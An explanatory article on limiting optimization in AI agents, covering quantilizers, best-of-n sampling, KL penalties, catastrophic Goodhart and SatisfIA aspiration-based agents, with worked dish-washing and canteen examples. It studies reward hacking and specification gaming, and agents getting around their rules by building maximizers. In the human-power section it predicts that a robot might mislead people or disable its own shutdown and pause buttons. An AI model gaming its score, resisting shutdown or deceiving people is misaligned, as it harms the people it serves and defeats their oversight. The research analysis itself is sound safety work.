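According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore costs at most 10 times as much as relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the recordings, turning the plates over has a hidden cost of 10, so the average hidden cost is 0.01. With q = 0.1, the average rises to 0.1, which is exactly the limit. The designer needs to know only that people seldom incur the hidden cost, not what it is.

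The cap also applies to handing decisions to a maximizer, which is the most direct way for an agent to get around its own rule. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid doing this if it would be bizarre under the base distribution. If people washing dishes build a maximizer one time in a billion, a robot with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in a hundred million.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

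A hypothetical opponent can assign the hidden cost to any actions, as long as D's average cost stays at k. Given a decision rule, the opponent puts all the cost on the action that the rule takes most often relative to D. If the rule takes that action t times as often as D does, the rule's average cost is t·k.

To guarantee a cost of at most k/q, a rule must therefore keep every such ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest score within that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out. If a maximizer picks one of a million actions that are equally likely under D, that action's ratio is a million, and the ratio is unbounded for an action with zero probability under D.

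An ε-tolerance limits only the loss of score, so it can accept turning every plate over, whatever the hidden cost. A quantilizer limits how far the hidden cost can grow, but its score may be low. If everyone in the recordings was careless, even the top tenth might score only 6. Adding a random draw to the tolerance would not combine the two protections, because a robot that drew from the recordings within 0.4 of the best score would find only the trick of turning every plate over.

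### When the score leaves out something good

The proof assumes that U never leaves out a benefit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. Carey writes the designer's true reward as U + I, where I is the implicit reward that U omits, and assumes that I averages at least −k over the human demonstrations, because a teacher who forgets to mention something will still mostly do it right. The best strategy then depends on how large or small I can be.

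If I is never above some limit c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee:

true reward ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.01, c = 0 and q = 0.1, the robot is guaranteed 9.33, as the table shows. But if some ways of washing might be worth up to 1 point more than their score, the guarantee falls to 0.33, because the average of −0.01 could then come from a bonus of 1 on every action the quantilizer discards and a loss of about 9 on every action it keeps.

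If I has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing U or imitating the demonstrations, depending on the numbers. Suppose no action is more than 0.5 worse than its score. An opponent who chooses I can make every action the quantilizer keeps 0.5 worse than its score, and balance the average by making the actions it discards better than theirs. The maximizer also loses at most 0.5, but it starts from a higher score, so its guarantee is better.

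If I is unbounded above and below, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. An opponent can assign an enormous benefit to an action that the quantilizer takes less often than D would, and an enormous loss to one that it takes more often. The two cancel out only for an agent that copies D exactly.

Quantilizing therefore suits tasks in which the score includes most of the possible benefits. A camera's count of clean plates might be close to such a score, since a plate can't be much better than clean. When an agent has wide-ranging effects on the world, it is much harder to rule out large benefits that the score leaves out.

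Carey also considers agents that combine the two aims in the usual way, by maximizing a weighted sum of the score and their similarity to the demonstrations. Such an agent can still settle on a single action, so its possible loss can be arbitrarily large if there are enough actions to choose from.

### Three tasks with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks whose scores invite specification gaming.

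| Task | Recorded games | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | To reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | To stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

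For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by score and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q. The imitator learned from all the games. The networks for the first two tasks had two layers of 20 units, and pinball needed a larger one that could process images. Carey reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning agents, and the one for pinball trained on 50 million frames.

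The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true reward in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. With larger values of q, it hardly improved on imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

Quantilization probably worked in Hopper because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of games by score were good games. In theory, pinball should have been the most favourable of the three cases, because it is the only one where the implicit reward can never be positive. But the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer with full knowledge of D, and these networks only approximated one from a sample. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

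### Tasks with many steps

Applying a quantilizer separately to each step of a task can fail to limit optimization over the whole task. With q = 0.5, each step may be twice as likely as it would be for a person. Over 20 steps, this doubling multiplies to a factor of about a million, so the robot could routinely carry out a plan that people would follow once in a million attempts, even though no single step looks unusual. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

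Quantilizing once over complete plans brings the cap back to 1/q. The designer then needs a base distribution over complete plans, and there are fewer human examples of longer plans.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes quantilizers that draw from states instead of plans. In a few "corrupt" states, the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one. The simplest agent explores every state, picks one with an observed reward of at least M, and stays in it. The agent picks uniformly at random among these states, so it uses no human base distribution.

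Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that 0.1% of states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues set M to 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968, and assume that at least 3.2% of states reach that level. At most one in 32 of these states is corrupt. Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, the agent averages at least 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94 per step, so it loses no more than about 0.06.

The result depends on what the agent randomizes over. If one door leads to an honest state and 99 lead to the same corrupt one, an agent that picks a door at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks a state at random does so half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies has the same flaw as picking doors, because there may be hundreds of ways to reach the rack and turn the plates over. The general version of the agent therefore chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supplying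 the reward for one policy, then draws a state at random and follows the policy attached to it. Policies that collect reward from many states are more likely to be chosen, because a few corrupt states can do them less damage.

The guarantee for this version is weak when an agent has to spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. This version also requires the agent to evaluate every policy, which makes it impractical.

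Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, an ordinary learning agent saw an average reward of 0.92 but actually earned 0.01. The quantilizing agent with M = 0.8 also saw 0.92 but earned 0.77. With a single goal tile it earned only 0.05, and lowering M to 0.2 raised that to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because the agent stays on the tile it draws, which is sometimes the corrupt one.

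Kosoy, whose delegating agent asks an adviser before taking risks, has worked out a version for MDPs that keeps a base policy. It assumes that each state has its own hidden cost and that the costs add up over time. The agent maximizes

average reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of its time in that state to the base policy's)

where time is discounted in the same way as reward, and η is the average hidden cost the base policy might have. If people leave plates upside down in the rack 0.1% of the time, a robot that does so 1% of the time has a ratio of 10. The ratio applies to the whole course of behaviour, so it cannot build up unnoticed from step to step.

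The resulting policy may have to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy, but it can choose actions based only on the current state. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, so in this setting quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing. The algorithm needs a correct model of the MDP and of how the base policy behaves.

### What the base distribution lets through

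A quantilizer can multiply any harm already in its base distribution. If people start a kitchen fire in one wash-up out of 10,000, and the fire raises the score, a robot with q = 0.01 could start a fire in one wash-up out of 100. Even the base rate may be too high for harms this serious.

In practice the base distribution would probably be a learned model of what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents that must stay close to such a model. A Bayesian imitator will give reasonable probability to what the trusted person does, but it may also give some to things the person would never do. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator and still behave very differently from the person, and more training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. The paper's results concern a different limit, but a quantilizer also inherits any probability its imitator wrongly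 gives to such actions.

A very accurate imitator can cause the opposite problem. If it predicts with near certainty what a person will do next, the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from.

How much a quantilizer can achieve also depends on q. To find a plan that people would think of once in a billion tries, q has to be around one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the base level of hidden harm. In a very large space of plans, even a tiny fraction can include extreme ones. For example, if the base distribution generates computer programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ can select it every time. If a few thousand bits are enough to specify a dangerous maximizer, a quantilizer with a small enough q can select that maximizer. Such programs are much rarer in a base distribution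 made from human behaviour, but the protection still weakens as q shrinks.

This suggests using quantilizers for tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough. But they can't help when every high-scoring action exploits a flaw in the scoring, because no choice of q would separate the good actions from the bad.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties

Developers of language models already use a close relative of the quantilizer. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning a particular answer y when no two answers have the same score:

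F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, so F(y) − F⁻(y) is the original probability of y. Best-of-n picks y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, which is at most n times the original probability because F(y) and F⁻(y) are both at most 1. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most n.

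For the same cap, a quantilizer gets better scores than best-of-n. The best of 10 samples beats a fresh sample about 91% of the time, while an answer picked at random from the top tenth does so 95% of the time. Best-of-n is easier to run because it needs only n samples and a way to compare them, but a developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one at random from the best 100.

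In training, the usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

KL = average, under the new policy, of log(new probability / original probability)

Maximizing U minus β times this quantity multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), so an answer with a high enough score can become far more likely than before.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, although researchers often used it as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is. For n = 10 the bound is about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Both have the same cap on probability ratios, but KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas the cap limits the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For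 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, which include KL and put more weight on the largest ratios as their order increases. At infinite order, the bound for best-of-n is log n, the logarithm of the cap.

### Rare but enormous errors

The difference between an average and a maximum matters when a proxy's error is occasionally huge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxy scores of the form U = W + X, where W is the true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If X is heavy-tailed and W is not, they prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but an average W no better than the original's.

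Suppose the original policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the original 99% of the time and picks outcomes that score above 1,000 the other 1%. This adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead picks outcomes that score above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, it still adds at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Choosing rarer and more extreme scores can therefore make the KL penalty arbitrarily small without reducing this gain. Such a policy is also hard to spot because it almost always behaves normally.

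A cap on probability ratios prevents this. The first policy makes scores above 1,000 ten million times as likely as before, and the second makes scores above a million ten trillion times as likely. With a cap of 100, scores above 1,000 could add at most 0.00015 points to the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the same research, lists a cap like the quantilizer's as a remedy and reports that such a cap still improves W when the error is heavy-tailed.

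However, the cap has to stay fixed. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random from the outcomes scoring above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. If the agent draws from the original policy, this is the same as quantilizing, with q equal to the share of outcomes above the threshold. Suppose W and the error X are independent and X has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises and q shrinks, the average W falls back to its original level, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. If X instead has a light enough tail and W has no upper limit, the average W rises without limit.

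Independence is a strong assumption. If the error varies widely for mediocre answers and is zero for very good and very bad ones, mediocre answers can get all the highest scores even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw W fall with reward models whose errors may have been light-tailed.

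Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of over 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and scores tied to real-world outcomes such as financial returns are more likely to be heavy-tailed.

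Even with a heavy-tailed score, training won't necessarily find a catastrophic policy. A reader of the post observed that developers should notice rewards extreme enough to change what the model learns. Developers can also cap the score, although a trading agent with a capped score would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Both kinds of restraint can fail if they apply only to individual actions. The discussion of the post gives the example of a car on a cliff road. A slightly higher chance of one sharp turn barely changes the probabilities of the car's actions, but it can send the car over the edge. Kosoy's version limits how much more time the car spends in each state, so the fall would count as a large change.

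### More samples without more optimization

Recent work on language models mostly tries to keep the benefit of a large n without the decline in W that follows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss from best-of-n has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other can grow as e√n, where e is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, because a larger sample is also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 can therefore make the second part ten times as large.

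Even with the best possible n, reducing e by a factor of 1,000 may reduce the loss by a factor of only 100. Best-of-n does better if the maximum ratio of the ideal policy's probabilities to the original model's is modest. But Huang and colleagues expect this maximum to be far larger than the average ratio in most cases.

They trace the weakness to n having two jobs. It sets both how much computing the developer spends and how hard the system optimizes. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by

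max(0, (U − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the restraint and λ is a cutoff chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff get no probability, as with a quantilizer. Above the cutoff, a quantilizer multiplies every answer's probability by the same 1/q, a KL penalty makes the multiplier grow exponentially with the score, and this method makes it grow in a straight line. Since scores have an upper limit, so does the multiplier.

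With β fixed, extra samples only make the method more exact, and its loss stays within the guarantee however many the developer draws. If β is also well chosen, no method can guarantee much better. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy held up. Similarly, a quantilizer can use more computation to draw more samples without optimizing harder, provided q stays the same. In both cases the developer still has to choose how strongly to restrain optimization, and the ideal setting depends on errors that nobody can measure exactly.

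Other methods choose among the n answers less strictly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the highest. As n grows, the method's output approaches the policy that a KL penalty would produce. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing a flawed score too hard must eventually reduce true reward. It also presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the setting at which to stop.

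*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward models err mainly on answers unlike those in their training data, so it makes best-of-n selection pessimistic about such answers. In its experiments, the performance of standard best-of-n again rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. This version resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent more than a quantilizer, because it still looks for the best answer but marks down unfamiliar ones.

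## Can an agent aim at a target instead of a maximum?

Satisficers and quantilizers both use a score on which higher is better, though neither has to maximize it. Many tasks have no such score. For example, when someone fills a sink to wash dishes, the water should cover the plates but not overflow.

SatisfIA, a research project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents for goals of this kind. The designer picks a measurable quantity and an acceptable value or range for it, which the project calls an aspiration. Unlike Simon's aspiration level, which was only a minimum, this target can also be missed by overshooting. In one of the project's examples, an AI system that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

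Like Armstrong's doubly bounded agent, an agent with such a goal gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, but it might still create one. The team leaves this problem outside the project's scope.

### Filling the sink

Suppose the robot should add 5 litres of water on average. If it starts with the jug, its later choices can bring the expected total to anything from 0 to 4 litres; if it starts with the hose, anything from 6 to 10. The robot calculates these intervals in advance, using one recursion like the one for V* to find the highest expected total and another to find the lowest.

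An agent could average 5 litres by tossing a coin and adding either 10 litres or none. This method would be disastrous in a larger task. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate might toss a coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

SatisfIA's basic algorithm stays closer to the target:

1. For each action, find the reachable total closest to the target. This is 4 for the jug and 6 for the hose.
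2. Pick one action whose total is at or below the target and one whose total is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. The hose gets a probability of (5 − 4)/(6 − 4) = ½.
4. Take the chosen action, observe the new state, and set a new target for it.

The robot now expects to add either 4 litres or 6, never 5. To get 4 litres from the jug, it has to use it as much as it can, and to get only 6 from the hose, it has to use it as little as it can. So after the coin toss, this non-maximizing agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer.

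The team knows this and suggests calculating the intervals from more moderate policies. If the robot counts on only 1 to 3 litres from the jug and 7 to 9 from the hose, it will aim for 3 litres with the jug or 7 with the hose. The average is still 5 and the robot pushes neither tool to its limit, but the sink ends up further from 5 litres each time.

### Passing the target on

If the target is 3 litres, the robot can reach it with the jug alone. Suppose half of all jugs leak, and the robot finds out only after picking one up. It can add 0 to 6 litres with a sound jug and 0 to 2 with a leaky one, so the average it can add ranges from 0 to 4. The target of 3 is three quarters of the way up that range, so the robot aims for three quarters of the maximum for whichever jug it has. It adds 4.5 litres with a sound jug and 1.5 with a leaky one, for an average of 3.

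Keeping the target at 3 would not work, because a leaky jug can supply only 2 litres and the average would be 2.5. The robot has to overshoot with a sound jug to make up for the leaky ones. Overshooting makes sense for a recurring task in which the errors cancel out, such as buying apples every week for a household that keeps a few in stock, but less so for a single sink. An owner who wants 3 litres would probably prefer getting 3 with a sound jug and 2 with a leaky one, even though the average is below 3.

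The expected total provably equals the target exactly, as long as the target lies within the starting state's interval. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, when there is nothing left to add. If the algorithm hits its target on average from every state that can follow an action, it also does so for the action itself, because putting each new target at the same relative position in its interval preserves the average. It then hits the target for the state before the action, because the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities that make their targets average to the state's target.

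The proof assumes a finite task in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the state rules out returns. The proof also assumes that the agent's model has the right probabilities. If 70% of jugs leak and the robot believes that half do, it will add 2.4 litres on average instead of 3.

### Several measures at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures. Suppose the owner wants an average of 4 to 6 litres of water and 10 to 20 millilitres of soap. On a graph with water on one axis and soap on the other, the acceptable averages form a rectangle, called the aspiration set. Other convex shapes with flat sides work too, so an owner can build a trade-off into the goal, such as buying ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most €1 each.

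The averages that the robot can reach form a second shape, the feasibility set. It is convex because the robot can choose at random between any two policies, but it may have very many corners. The algorithm therefore replaces it with a simplex, a shape with d + 1 corners for d measures, such as a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy.

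For example, one reference policy might add 12 litres of water and no soap, another 60 millilitres of soap and no water, and a third nothing. Choosing among them with probabilities of 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 gives an average of 5 litres of water and 15 millilitres of soap, so the robot can reach that point. The triangle lies inside the feasibility set, so the algorithm may overlook some reachable averages but never aims for an unreachable one.

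At each step, the robot selects one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner, instead of following one of these policies throughout. It shifts the aspiration set into each candidate's triangle, shrinking the set if necessary. Then it looks for probabilities for the candidates that make the freely selected action as likely as possible while keeping the overall average acceptable. The other candidates correct for that action when it leads away from the target.

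At each step, this takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. If the aspiration set is itself a simplex, the time grows no faster than the fourth power of d, so doubling the number of measures can make it take up to 16 times as long. Before the task starts, the algorithm must also evaluate the reference policies, which takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

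No one has proven a limit on how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues tested their search method on random decision trees with about a million end states, running 1,000 simulations for each number of measures from one to eight. On average, they had to try fewer than 2d + 1 policies, where d is the number of measures, so fewer than 17 for eight measures.

A measure can also record whether an event happens, so that its average is the probability of that event. The owner could require at least a 95% chance of clean plates and at most a 1% chance of a flood. Such requirements avoid much of the trouble with averages, since a robot that only has to average 5 litres may occasionally flood the kitchen.

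A designer can even start with an ordinary satisficing goal. Suppose the robot has only the jug and must add at least 3 litres on average, so its aspiration runs from 3 litres to the maximum of 4. If the jug turns out to be sound, the robot could add 6 litres, but the algorithm sets its new aspiration at 4.75 to 5.75 litres. This rules out adding the full 6 litres, although the original goal allowed it.

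### Using the freedom for safety

Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, will maximize a score, while a great many can meet an aspiration. Heitzig's answer to the argument about power-seeking was to select among them by explicit safety criteria. The freely selected action at each step is where these criteria come in. The team has proposed several:

- Low variance. The robot prefers actions that keep the actual total close to its average.
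- Low disordering potential. This measures how unpredictable the robot could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. Formally, it is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. If every action has a certain result and leads to a different state, it is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A robot with three choices at each of two remaining steps has nine.
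- Similarity to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people.
- A small distance between the state of the world at the end of the task and at the start.

Simpler criteria that look only one step ahead can lead an agent to take extreme actions. In one of the team's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. One criterion is meant to avoid extreme targets by keeping the target near the middle of what the agent can still reach. The agent picks six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then does nothing for the rest of the week. Under another criterion, which favours small daily harvests, the agent does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and has to pick six on each of the last two. Both agents take the most extreme action on two of the seven days, although picking two apples a day would have been enough.

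The team also warns against strictly minimizing a combined safety score, because that score would be another imperfect objective. They would instead have the agent choose actions at random, giving safer-looking ones a higher probability.

SatisfIA presents its approach as a response to Goodhart's law and says that satisficing does not address the problem. I think this overstates what targets can do. A robot that has to show exactly ten white plates can still meet its target by turning the dirty ones over. That trick is predictable and changes little in the kitchen, so of the criteria above, only similarity to what people do would clearly count against it.

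### Learning to hit a target

The algorithms above plan with a model that someone has to supply. Before the project turned to planning, an intern working with Heitzig spent two months on agents that learn from experience instead. These agents used variants of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and updates it after every reward.

In the first version, the agent aimed at each step for a value that was a fixed fraction λ of the way from the value of its worst action to that of its best. With λ = 1 it was a maximizer. In a repeated bandit task, where actions affect only the immediate reward, the average total rose linearly with λ. Where actions also affect later states, λ was a poor guide to the total. In one small example the expected total is 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 gets on average 5 out of a possible 20. In a boat-racing game on a grid, the total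 also seemed to rise quadratically with λ.

The second version let the designer state the desired total and adjusted it at each step, much like the planning algorithm, but it was unstable. Simply subtracting each reward from the target gave better results in the tests, although that method has no general guarantee.

Aiming at a target is difficult because it requires accurate value estimates, while maximizing only requires ranking the actions correctly. A maximizing robot that estimates scrubbing at 5 and rinsing at 4 will scrub, which is correct even if the true values are 9.5 and 8. A robot with the same estimates that aims for a total of 5 will also scrub, but it will end up with 9.5. The learning agents initially estimated values too low, so they took high-scoring actions early in each episode and overshot the target. They later learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each episode.

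A third version learned its upper and lower limits separately. Its estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, but after a million, adjusting the target worked as well as subtraction in both the bandit task and the boat race. The method did poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit, possibly because the agent learning the lower limit mostly stayed in one corner. Based on preliminary experiments, Dima and colleagues still consider learning viable for a single measure.

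### Standards from people and from reward models

In these designs, someone has to choose the target, but it could instead come from people's behaviour. Imitation learning methods often assume that the people they copy are close to optimal. *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2024) points out that a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied just to have avoided a crash.

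*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims to find a policy that exceeds the demonstrator's own standards, including on demonstrations it has not seen, without estimating those standards. The method applies these standards to parts of demonstrations as well as whole ones, so the learner concentrates on copying the best parts. The paper reports much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods achieve, with competitive scores on the true objective. The demonstrator's standards are only a minimum, so this kind of satisficing does not limit how far above them the learner goes.

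*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method for guiding a language model as it writes, without retraining it. SITAlign maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and keeps others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. To check whether a threshold made sense, the researchers had a model with 7 billion parameters write 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 as harmless.

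SITAlign works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It takes the likeliest next tokens and estimates, from sample continuations, how the finished answer would score on each criterion. With one primary score U₁ and one secondary score U₂, it multiplies each token's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^((U₁ + λU₂)/β)

Here β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. λ, now the weight on the secondary score, should be just large enough for the answer to meet the threshold. If the answer would meet the threshold without it, λ is zero.

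Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. One leads to a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −16, the other to 1 and −8. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the model picks the first token 73% of the time, and harmlessness averages −13.8. Raising λ to 1/8 makes the tokens equally likely again and brings the average to exactly −12. The model still picks the token that leads to −16 half the time, because the threshold applies to the average.

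Calculating λ exactly for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates it. With helpfulness as the main score and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat the best existing method for combining several scores by 22.3% in win-tie rate. This is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated a method's answer at least as helpful as the other answer. With a threshold on humour instead, the margin was about 10%.

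These gains are in helpfulness, which SITAlign still maximizes, subject to the pull towards the original model. The threshold guards only against problems that the secondary score detects.

### Softly maximizing human power

SatisfIA began with the working hypothesis that nobody should let a powerful agent maximize any function of the state of the world. Heitzig's more recent work departs from this. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that "softly" maximizes the power of the people around it, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The agent doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. For every goal a person might have, it estimates the probability C that the person would achieve it, and then calculates

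power = log₂ (Σ C²)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has at best a 50% chance of getting any particular one, and so has 0 bits. The agent then combines everyone's power in a way that favours those with the least. If it takes away one person's last choice between two options, it can't make up for that by giving one other person who already has two options any number of extra ones.

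The maximization is soft because the measure may leave out important aspects of power, which full maximization could damage. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of axioms. Under its rule, each additional bit on the measure makes an action 2^β times as likely. With β = 5, one bit makes an action 32 times as likely, and ten bits about 10¹⁵ times. Like a KL penalty, and unlike a quantilizer, this rule has no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become, so it comes close to full maximization when the differences between actions are large.

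They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that an agent could pursue another goal as long as human power never fell below its starting level. That would be a true threshold, but they warn that it may be impossible to meet.

The only experiment so far is small. In the 2025 paper, a robot shared a grid with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

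The rest of the evidence is mathematical analysis of simple situations. It shows, for instance, that the robot should sometimes ask people to confirm their orders. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, asking once raises the discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time isn't worth the extra delay.

Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because losing its help permanently would leave them with less power. If it considered its help important enough, it would disable the pause button too. A robot that overestimated its usefulness could therefore stop people from switching it off, even though its objective is to give them more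 power.

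## How do the rules compare on one decision, and how would a designer set them?

In this invented example, a canteen robot has to choose among five kinds of plan for the evening clean-up. A is a quick rinse, B is a proper scrub, and C is a scrub after a hot soak. D uses a harsh detergent that leaves a residue on the plates. E runs the boiler far past its safety limit, which leaves the plates spotless but wrecks the kitchen. The base share is how often the human staff choose each kind.

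| Plan | Base share | Proxy score (U) | Value to the owner (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| B | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| C | 9% | 90 | 88 |
| D | 0.9% | 95 | 60 |
| E | 0.1% | 100 | −1,000 |

A maximizer picks E. An imitator chooses each plan as often as the staff do, so its average W is the sum of each plan's W times that plan's share. For a quantilizer, the average is the same sum over only the plans it keeps, divided by q.

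| Rule | Average U | Average W |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | −1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 95.5 | (0.54 − 1)/0.01 = −46 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 90.55 | (7.92 + 0.54 − 1)/0.1 = 74.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 75.14 | (21 + 7.92 + 0.54 − 1)/0.4 = 71.15 |
| Imitator | 60.06 | 30 + 21 + 7.92 + 0.54 − 1 = 58.46 |

A satisficer with a tolerance of ε = 10 accepts any plan that scores at least 90, so it may choose C, D or E. Its W can range from −1,000 to 88. If it chooses the three equally often, W averages (88 + 60 − 1,000)/3 = −284. If it chooses them in proportion to their base shares, it behaves like the quantilizer with q = 0.1, and W averages 74.6. A satisficer with a threshold of M = 90 accepts the same three plans and may also choose any of them.

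A stricter tolerance makes things worse, because with ε = 9 the satisficer must reject C, the best plan for the owner, and choose between D and E.

An agent with a target of U = 90 can meet it by always choosing C, which gives a W of 88. It can also meet the target on average by choosing A 20% of the time and E 80% of the time. The average U is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, but the average W is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−1,000) = −790.

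So the same tolerance or the same target can lead to either a good evening or a wrecked kitchen. Much of the safety depends on how the agent chooses among the plans that pass. The quantilizer does well at q = 0.1 because it draws plans in proportion to how often the staff choose them, and the staff rarely choose E.

### If the dangerous plan is more common

The quantilizer's result depends heavily on how rare E is. The next table varies E's base share and adjusts A's to compensate. With E at 1%, the top tenth has room for only 8.1 of C's 9 percentage points, and W averages (−10 + 0.54 + 0.081 × 88)/0.1 = −23.3.

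| Rule | E at 0.01% | E at 0.1% | E at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 51.9 | −46 | −1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 84.2 | 74.6 | −23.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 47.1 |
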